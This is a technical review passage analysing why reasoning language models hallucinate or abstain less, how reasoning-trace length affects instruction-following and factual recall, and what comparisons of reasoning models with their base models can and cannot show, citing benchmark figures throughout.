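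### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation for missing abstentions. It argues that even before any reasoning training, a base model will make some factual errors. This happens even if its training text is free of errors, because the model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Some of a reasoning model's wrong answers are therefore likely to come from its base model.

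Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. A model that is 10% sure of a date earns 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including IFEval and MMLU-Pro, graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

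They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which by its own formula belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 60% sure expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = +0.2$ and should answer.

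Under the same rule, the ranking of o1 and o3 on PersonQA depends on the threshold. o3 wins 59 to 47 under right-or-wrong grading, but o1 wins 31 to 26 with a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. They tie at a threshold of 41%, because o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1 and got 12 more right, or 41% of the extra attempts. These scores only regrade existing answers. Neither model was told about a penalty, and a model that was told might have abstained more.

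The reward in plain RLVR has the same form as these tests, so the argument applies directly to training. Experiments that vary only the reward have found that RLVR can remove abstentions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that search tools won't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. They also argue that the existing good hallucination tests are too few to outweigh the many prominent tests that penalize abstention, so the prominent ones have to change. They concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error and the different ways of hedging, but think it better than having no third category. The rule assumes that a model has some usable estimate of its own confidence. They cite earlier studies that found signals of accuracy in models' internal activations, and suggest testing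 this assumption by checking whether error rates fall as the stated threshold rises.

The argument is weaker at explaining any particular regression. Kalai and colleagues trained no models to test it. Right-or-wrong benchmarks were also common before o3, and an unchanged incentive can't by itself explain why o3 abstained less than o1. OpenAI would also have to have optimized more strongly for that incentive when training o3 than when training o1, which is plausible but unverified.

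### Did the o3 pattern persist?

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis has run AA-Omniscience, a test that scores a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. Any two of a model's net score, accuracy and hallucination rate (as the company defines it) are enough to calculate its shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Question set | Right, % | Wrong, % | Abstained or partly answered, % |
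|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The first two rows use figures from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, so the 10-point difference in wrong answers comes entirely from abstention. The GPT-5.5 row uses an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which the newsletter karozieminski reported. That hallucination rate is worse than GPT-5's 81%, but wrong answers as a share of all questions fell by 12 points because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly. OpenAI's models continued to abstain less, as o3 had, but without o3's rise in wrong answers.

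Abstentions rose again with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Whatever Sol's accuracy was, these figures mean that the number of wrong answers across all questions fell by at least 44%, mostly because Astra declined or only partly answered questions that Sol would have got wrong.

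The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models could already answer, so these results aren't comparable with the rows above. Fable 5.1's accuracy is 9 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 lies between them, with a net score of 48 at its highest effort setting. Its accuracy at that setting was no more than about 66%, which puts its wrong answers at 18% or less and its abstentions at 16% or more.

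Developers' own system cards are less consistent. According to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic graded Claude Mythos Preview's answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain and used the net score as its main measure. On a set of hard factual questions, 60.1% of the answers were correct and 12.9% were uncertain, which leaves 27.0% incorrect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for such errors, but it gives no PersonQA results or abstention rate. This choice of questions could favour any new model. If some of the flagged conversations came from Sol, a model that erred just as often but on different questions would still look better than Sol.

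OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a hallucination rate from another internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the published rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the testing setup and the run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI hadn't even disclosed the number of test questions.

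*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, made partly because some reference answers in the public test SimpleQA were wrong. A wrong reference answer makes a right answer count as a hallucination but doesn't affect how abstentions are scored, so models that attempt more questions look worse than they are.

### Why comparing generations can't name a training stage

o1 and o3 are both products of large-scale reinforcement learning. Comparing them therefore can't show what happens when a developer adds reinforcement learning, only what happened when OpenAI changed an undisclosed set of things between two models that both had it. Astra makes the difficulty plainer. OpenAI describes its reasoning training in almost the same words as it used for o3, yet Astra abstains far more than its predecessor. OpenAI also writes that its alignment work on Astra ranged from the pretraining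 data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so even a real improvement has several possible sources.

Comparisons between developers leave even more possible explanations. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, June 2026) lists hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis ranging from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and attributes the high rates to model size and training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about twice as large as GLM-5.2, but the two models also come from different companies that used different data and rewards, and the two rates alone can't show which of these differences is responsible.

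Training on human preferences may also reduce abstentions, and most commercial models get it as well as RLVR. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model, which learns human preferences and scores responses during this training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with hedges such as "I think" an average of −1.86. A reward that penalizes hedging this strongly could plausibly discourage abstaining too, though the two aren't the same. A developer who sees abstentions disappear after "reinforcement learning" would have to test the model between the two kinds of training before attributing the change to RLVR.

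## Testing whether long reasoning causes the drop

If a drop survives the scoring checks and isn't just a loss of abstentions, the next thing to test is trace length, which takes new sampling but no training. The tester keeps the weights fixed, changes how much the model writes before it answers, and asks the same questions again. There are several ways to do this:

- Switch thinking off. Hybrid models, which developers train to answer with or without a trace, have a setting for this. With other open models, the tester can fill in an empty reasoning block so that the model goes straight to its answer.
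- Set a token budget or an effort level.
- Force continuation. Each time the model tries to end its trace, the tester appends the word "Wait" and the model keeps writing. This method, known as budget forcing, comes from *s1* (2025).
- Repeat the instruction at the end of the trace.
- Replace the trace with meaningless filler of a chosen length.

### Why sorting outputs by length proves little

Hard questions produce both longer traces and more failures. This alone can create a strong correlation between trace length and failure rate, so comparing the failure rates of short and long traces in saved outputs is not enough to show that long reasoning causes failures.

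*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of instruction-following in mathematics that attaches instructions to 420 problems. Ninety problems come from each of four sets, ranging from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions, and 60 come from AIME 2024 and 2025. The instructions use 15 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three.

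For a problem with $n$ constraints, let $\mathbb{I}(C_i)$ be 1 if the response satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Hard and soft accuracy are then

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(C_i), \qquad \mathrm{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(C_i)$$

A response that satisfies two of three constraints gets 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. A separate score, correctness, measures whether the response solves the problem. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of only 50.71%.

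Fu and colleagues sorted three models' outputs into six bins by trace length, and both accuracy measures fell as traces got longer. But all three models also obeyed fewer instructions on harder problems. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy was 73.33% on GSM8K and 18.33% on AIME. Even if those rates were the same at every trace length, the bins could show a drop because they contained different mixes of problems. If 90% of the shortest traces came from GSM8K and 10% from AIME, and the longest traces had the opposite mix, hard accuracy would fall 44 points, from 68% in the shortest bin to 24% in the longest.

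This doesn't rule out length as the cause either, since hard problems may cause failures by lengthening the trace. Comparing several responses to the same question is a better test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per question, ranked them by length and averaged the accuracy at each rank, so every rank covered the same questions. On simple counting questions padded with five irrelevant mathematical statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer.

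Ranking responses within a question removes differences in difficulty, but a response may be long because the model had already gone wrong and was trying to recover. When Gema and colleagues instead set R1's reasoning budget in the prompt, the steep decline didn't appear. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini rose with the requested budget but fell with the natural length of their responses. The budget results are better evidence about the effect of length because the tester chose the length, although the wording of the request could also affect accuracy.

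### Checking that the length changed

Asking a model to think less doesn't always work. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Thinking still wrote 575 tokens on average when told not to reason, while the non-thinking version wrote 24. Filling in an empty reasoning block is more reliable, but the model may then reason in its visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports this behavior with thinking switched off, particularly on open-ended questions.

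A test of this kind should report how many tokens each model wrote before its answer, including any reasoning outside the trace. *s1* proposes a "control" score for this purpose, the share of runs in which the thinking length fell within the intended range.

### Instruction-following

Fu and colleagues ran their forced-continuation test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. Problem difficulty can't explain the drop, because the problems stayed the same. But the test covered one small model and only the 90 GSM8K problems, where a soft accuracy near 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points. A trace with eight forced "Waits" is also unlike what the model learned to write, so forcing the continuations may itself cause some of the drop.

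Fu and colleagues suspected that long traces hurt instruction following because they put more text between the instruction and the answer. They tested this by appending "Wait" to the trace and repeating the constraint. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, a gain of 65 problems, or about 4.5 unpaired standard errors. Its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, or about 1.9 standard errors. Repeating the constraint lengthened the trace, so the gain suggests that distance from the instruction matters more than length itself.

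The other two models benefited less. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, while its correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, an RL-only model, soft accuracy hardly changed (32.26% to 33.14%) and correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. If a reminder right before the answer doesn't help, the model's poor compliance probably isn't due to the distance between the instruction and the answer.

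A reminder might also help a model that never had any reasoning training. To blame a regression on distance, we therefore need to show that the reminder helps the later model more than the earlier one.

Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the weights. They continued RLVR on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with four different limits on response length and gave no reward to responses over the limit.

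| Response limit in RLVR | Hard accuracy, % | Problems out of 420 | Soft accuracy, % | Average on five math tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 72 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1k tokens | 19.05 | 80 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2k tokens | 16.43 | 69 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4k tokens | 16.91 | 71 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8k tokens | 14.29 | 60 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

They conclude that hard and soft accuracy both decline consistently as the limit rises, but the evidence is weak. Hard accuracy rises slightly between 2k and 4k tokens, and the drop from 72 problems before training to 60 at the 8k limit is only 1.1 unpaired standard errors. Even the largest difference, 80 against 60, is 1.9 standard errors, and these standard errors don't include variation between training runs. The limit also changes more than length, because at 1k tokens the model can seldom finish a hard problem in time to earn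 a reward, so it learns mostly from easy ones.

Another test is to ask chat models without reasoning training to reason step by step. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a test with several interdependent constraints per instruction. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models. Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

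The effect was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model. It scored 90.6% on IFEval with thinking off and 90.2% with thinking on. On ComplexBench, it scored 69.8% and 69.0%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of the 0.4-point difference could be as high as 1.8 points. The effect of prompting a chat model to reason may therefore be weak evidence of what a trained reasoning trace does.

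Li and colleagues also read the responses in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with tasks such as writing valid JSON or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model planned its content and then exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. The researchers also measured attention, which is how heavily the model weights each earlier token when it writes the next one. After reasoning, the model gave less weight to the words of the constraint while writing its answer. This fits the finding that reminders help, but it doesn't prove that lower attention caused the failures.

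### Factual recall with thinking on and off

Thinking often helps on factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested six models on 800 SimpleQA questions with thinking off (or at its minimum, for the GPT-5 models) and with a modest amount of thinking. The share of questions a model declined to answer is 100% minus its shares of right and wrong answers.

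| SimpleQA, % (off → on) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

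The share of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly rose by 19 points with thinking on, because it attempted more questions. Of the answers it attempted, 70% were wrong with thinking off and 68% with thinking on. The two Qwen models gave far fewer wrong answers with thinking on, but only because they abstained more, and their accuracy fell slightly.

Thinking can raise a model's overall accuracy while making many of its right answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without thinking on each TriviaQA question. For Qwen3-8B, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of the questions and made a right answer wrong on 7.50%, a net gain of 4.24 points. All five Qwen3 sizes tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, gained overall, by between 3.7 and 6.9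 points.

The spoiled answers often followed traces with phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", and Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to unstable thinking rather than missing knowledge. But if the model samples its answers at random, two runs with thinking off would also disagree on some questions. The 7.50% therefore probably overstates the harm from thinking, and running the same mode twice would show by how much.

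### More thinking and factual errors

Results are less favorable in a different test, which adds more thinking to a model that already thinks. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, and 95% of the new wrong answers were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini's rate fell by 4.4 points with more thinking, mostly because it declined to answer instead.

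Zhao and colleagues think that long reasoning also makes gpt-oss-20b more confident in early mistakes. Their evidence is that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But if the high-effort traces were eight times as long, the wrong answer would have first appeared later than at low effort, after about three times as many tokens.

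With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes ran out before it finished thinking and then abstained. A larger budget let it finish and give a confident wrong answer. These extra errors come from removing the cutoff, so they don't show that a complete reasoning trace gets worse as it gets longer.

Reasoning budget had little effect on two benchmarks from 2026. On *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in a simulated grid world, GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate rose only from 7.2% to 8.1% at maximum effort, but its rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

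*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning models when asked about terms and entities that don't exist, but that a larger reasoning budget doesn't increase the rate. This would suggest that the cause is in the models' weights rather than the length of their reasoning. However, gpt-oss-20b often hit the token limit at medium and high effort, and responses cut off before the answer may not count as hallucinations, which could hide an increase.

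### Separating length from content

The most direct test of length is to replace the reasoning trace with filler, which contains no facts and no mistakes. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On *SimpleQA Verified*, accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off, 26.2% with filler and 27.9% with ordinary traces. Filler alone therefore provided 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained from thinking. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come only from being in thinking mode.

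Performance over repeated attempts improved with up to 2,048 tokens of filler, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This is good evidence that length alone can be harmful, though only for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an artificial kind of trace. The thinking traces in Zhao and colleagues' on/off comparison averaged only about 190 to 620 tokens on SimpleQA. If other models behave like Gemini 2.5 Flash, those traces were well within the range where extra length helps.

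The content of the reasoning also affects recall. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had recalled in its traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the list with thinking off. This improved recall more than filler of similar length did. False facts were associated with more wrong answers. On *SimpleQA Verified*, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact.

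Harder questions could explain part of that gap, so the researchers also compared traces within each question. They plotted each question's accuracy after false facts against its accuracy after correct ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no effect, which suggests that false facts lower accuracy somewhat. But some questions had as few as ten traces of one kind, and random error in the accuracy after correct facts also lowers the slope, so the true effect may be smaller.

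### Stored facts and recalled facts

Thinking can't create knowledge of an arbitrary fact. Let $A$ be the right answer to question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final answer after any amount of thinking without outside tools. Zhao and colleagues show that

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The final answer can't reveal more about the right one than the model's weights already do. If a change in thinking length restores a model's old score on such facts, training can't have erased them.

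In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a model has stored a fact. With thinking off, they give the model the text that precedes the fact in a Wikipedia article and check whether it can supply the missing name or date. They then ask four differently worded questions about the same fact, two of which reverse it by asking for the subject instead of the object.

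Across 13 models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't reliably recall without thinking. It helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. Running the same test on the models before and after a regression could show whether training damaged the stored facts or only the ability to recall them.

### What each pattern of results implies

Suppose the earlier model scores 80% with its usual short traces. The later model scores 70% with its usual long traces and 77% when limited to short ones. By the split introduced for mediators, 7 of the 10 lost points come from the extra length and 3 from the changed weights.

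| Result | What it implies about length |
|---|---|
| Longer traces hurt both models equally | Length is harmful whether or not the model has had the suspected training |
| Longer traces hurt only the later model | Training changed what the model does with a long trace |
| Real traces hurt, but filler of the same length doesn't | The content of the traces is the cause |
| A repeated instruction helps the later model more than the earlier one | Length hurts by separating the instruction from the answer |
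| Longer traces add wrong answers without reducing right ones | Length reduces abstention, with no sign of lost knowledge |

Turning thinking off to separate the effect of reasoning length from the effect of changed weights can mislead when the model is a hybrid. The developer may have trained it separately to answer well with thinking off, so a good score in that mode could hide damage from RLVR. For a model that always wrote a reasoning trace in training, a modest token budget is a fairer test than an empty reasoning block.

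## Comparing released models, and why this rarely settles the cause

If limiting the trace length doesn't restore the old score, the next step is to find out which training changed the model. The easiest way to get evidence is to test a matched pair of released models, a reasoning model and the model it started from, since this requires no training. The difference between their scores is the combined effect of all the training in between.

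Developers often don't release the starting model, so researchers use a stand-in, usually the ordinary chat model from the same family. Let $R$ be the reasoning model, $B$ its true starting point and $S$ the stand-in. Then

$$f(R) - f(S) = [f(R) - f(B)] + [f(B) - f(S)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the training, and the second is the error introduced by the stand-in, which can be large. R1 and the chat model V3 were both trained from V3-Base, so V3 is only a stand-in for R1's starting point. On SimpleQA, by DeepSeek's own scores, R1 is 10.0 points above V3-Base but only 5.2 above V3. On IFEval, R1's 83.3% is 24.7 points above V3-Base and 2.8 points below V3. The 2.8-point loss is only 1.3 unpaired standard errors, but whether R1 seems much better at following instructions or slightly worse still depends on which model it is compared with.

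### Six pairs and a verdict against reinforcement learning

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three hallucination tests. The reasoning models scored worse, which the abstract attributes to reinforcement learning. The conference version, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), makes the same claim.

Only two of the six reasoning models, R1 and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B, had large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. The other four are R1-Distill models (Qwen at 14, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama at 8 billion), which DeepSeek trained only by SFT. Li and Ng acknowledge this when they describe the models, and attribute the result to "RL or long CoT data" (chain-of-thought data, meaning reasoning traces), but their abstract leaves out the long CoT data. If the four distilled models did get worse, the direct cause was SFT, although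 reinforcement learning had shaped the traces they were trained on.

The paired models are also imperfect matches. Li and Ng compared each distilled model with a chat model of the same size, but DeepSeek had built the 14B and Llama models from base models. It built the two smallest from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, and that specialisation may have reduced their general knowledge before distillation began.

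In Li and Ng's results table, by contrast, OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored higher than the chat model GPT-4o on all three tests (62.4% against 59.0%, 70.2% against 62.6%, and 56.0% against 53.1%). OpenAI hasn't disclosed which model o1 was trained from, so this isn't a matched pair either, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reinforcement learning increases hallucination.

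To look for a mechanism, Li and Ng took 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 hadn't, and sorted R1's errors by hand. Most came from a wrong step in the trace. The next most common error was a final answer that contradicted a correct trace, and in some cases R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and abandoned it. They suggest that rewarding only final answers caused the faulty steps. But faulty steps would be common in the wrong answers of almost any model that writes out its reasoning, whatever its training. Li and Ng also didn't sort the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, where the trace may have helped.

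Li and Ng's theoretical argument has three parts. First, when a model has a small probability $p$ of answering correctly, a right-or-wrong reward gives a noisy training signal. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its mean, or about 10 times at $p = 1\%$. Second, the model must keep its outputs varied enough to find the rewarded ones, which they say raises the risk of hallucination. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and the error persists.

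The last part explains why RLVR might fail to correct an error, but not why it would create one. The first two parts concern the questions used in training, and the theorems don't connect them to worse recall of unrelated facts. None of the argument applies directly to the four distilled models.

### Twelve pairs sorted by training route

To avoid the labelling problem, Yao and colleagues sorted reasoning models by how their developers had trained them. They tested each model and its partner on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

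| Training route | Partner → reasoning model | SimpleQA, % | TriviaQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then RLVR | V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RLVR only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
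| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
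| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that a cold start followed by RLVR reduces hallucination, while either alone increases it. They suspect that reinforcement learning without a cold start is unstable, and that distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of reasoning but not to search its memory and retry. They didn't test either explanation by training a model.

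The pattern is clearest on TriviaQA, where all four models with both kinds of training gained at least 4 unpaired standard errors and all three RL-only models lost more than 5 points. On SimpleQA, two of the four gains (Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B) are within two standard errors of zero.

The distilled models' results are less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Three of their ten scores rose, and Yao and colleagues get a drop for every model only by averaging the two tests with equal weight, although TriviaQA has about four times as many questions as the other test. If each question counted equally, Qwen3-14B would have gained 0.9 points and the 70B model would have lost 0.1. Only R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a large loss.

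### Opposite verdicts on V3 and R1

Both studies tested V3 and R1. Yao and colleagues found that R1 was better, and Li and Ng found that it was worse.

| Test | Task | V3, % | R1, % | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall a short, obscure fact | 23.8 | 28.5 | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA | Recall a trivia answer | 76.8 | 79.0 | +2.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid stating a popular falsehood | 53.0 | 45.2 | −7.8 |
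| HalluQA | Answer truthfully in Chinese | 59.1 | 51.1 | −8.0 |
| HaluEval-QA | Pick the right one of two answers | 70.6 | 51.8 | −18.8 |

Every change is more than two unpaired standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The results might disagree because the tests count different things. Yao and colleagues report accuracy, which treats wrong answers and abstentions alike, while TruthfulQA scores truthfulness and counts "I have no comment" as truthful.

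Suppose one model answers 24% of questions correctly, gets 50% wrong and abstains on 26%, while another answers 28% correctly, gets 60% wrong and abstains on 12%. The second model is 4 points better on accuracy but 10 points worse on truthfulness. R1 may differ from V3 in this way, but neither study published the abstention rates needed to check.

Abstention is a less likely explanation for HaluEval-QA, which offers two answers. R1 scored 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which is strange for a model that answers 79% of trivia questions from memory. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and its chat counterpart 38.4%, both well below 50%, so a fault in extracting the models' answers may have affected this test.

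A third study, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), tested two of the same pairs on six sets of open-ended factual questions that call for long answers. Its scoring software splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. The average hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B. Because the rate is a share of claims, longer answers alone wouldn't raise it, but answers that go into more obscure detail could.

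Chen and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding neglected factual accuracy. This is compatible with the SimpleQA gain. R1 could recall more short facts than V3 and still make more unsupported claims when it writes several paragraphs, so the claim that R1 hallucinates more than V3 is too vague to be simply true or false.

The wording of the question can also affect the comparison. In *PhantomBench*, reasoning models were more likely than other models to abstain when asked whether an invented thing existed, but they failed more often when asked what it meant, when it happened or where it was. The paper cites Yao and colleagues and Li and Ng as evidence that reasoning models are more prone to hallucination, but doesn't mention the route on which all four models improved.

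### Problems with the twelve pairs

The R1 row can't show the effect of RLVR, because V3 had already been through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1's second round of SFT reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data, including factual questions, and its last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The 4.7-point gain is therefore the difference between the results of two long, partly overlapping training programmes.

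The Qwen3-32B row compares the same weights with thinking on and off, so it tests the effect of thinking. The 4.0-point gain on TriviaQA is within the range of 3.7 to 6.9 points that Wang and colleagues found across five Qwen3 sizes. The row can't show what training did, because both modes had the same training.

A better comparison model might even reverse the result on SimpleQA. Qwen3-32B scored 5.8% with thinking off and 6.7% with thinking on, while the smaller Qwen3-14B-Base scored 7.8%. Yao and colleagues couldn't test the 32B base model, but it would probably have done at least as well as the 14B one. If so, Qwen3-32B lost accuracy on SimpleQA during training, as Qwen3-14B did.

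This points to a bias across the whole comparison. Three of the four partners on the cold-start route are chat models or a chat mode, while almost all the partners on the other two routes are base models. If ordinary chat training lowers factual recall, chat partners are easier to match, which could explain some of the cold-start route's advantage.

The routes also use different model families. The cold-start models come from DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GLM-4, the RL-only models from MiMo and Qwen2.5, and the distilled ones from Qwen2.5, Llama and Qwen3. Only Qwen2.5-32B appears on two routes. RLVR alone lowered its scores by 3.8 points on SimpleQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA, while distillation lowered them by 2.3 and 1.1. The training questions also differed, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025),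 QwQ-32B is also based on Qwen2.5, so including it would have given Yao and colleagues a third Qwen2.5-based reasoning model of that size.

The most important omission is R1-Zero, whose SimpleQA score rose by 10.2 points after RLVR alone. RLVR without a cold start therefore doesn't damage factual recall in every model. R1-Zero is far larger than the three RL-only models that Yao and colleagues tested, and its training included science questions, but the comparison doesn't show whether either difference matters.

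The prompts may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. Yao and colleagues gave the chat models the same three worked examples as the base models for fairness, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples consistently make R1 worse. In this test, R1 scored 1.6 points and V3 1.1 points below DeepSeek's own SimpleQA figures for them, so the bias was small for that pair. It may have been larger for the small RL-only and distilled models, for which no such check exists.

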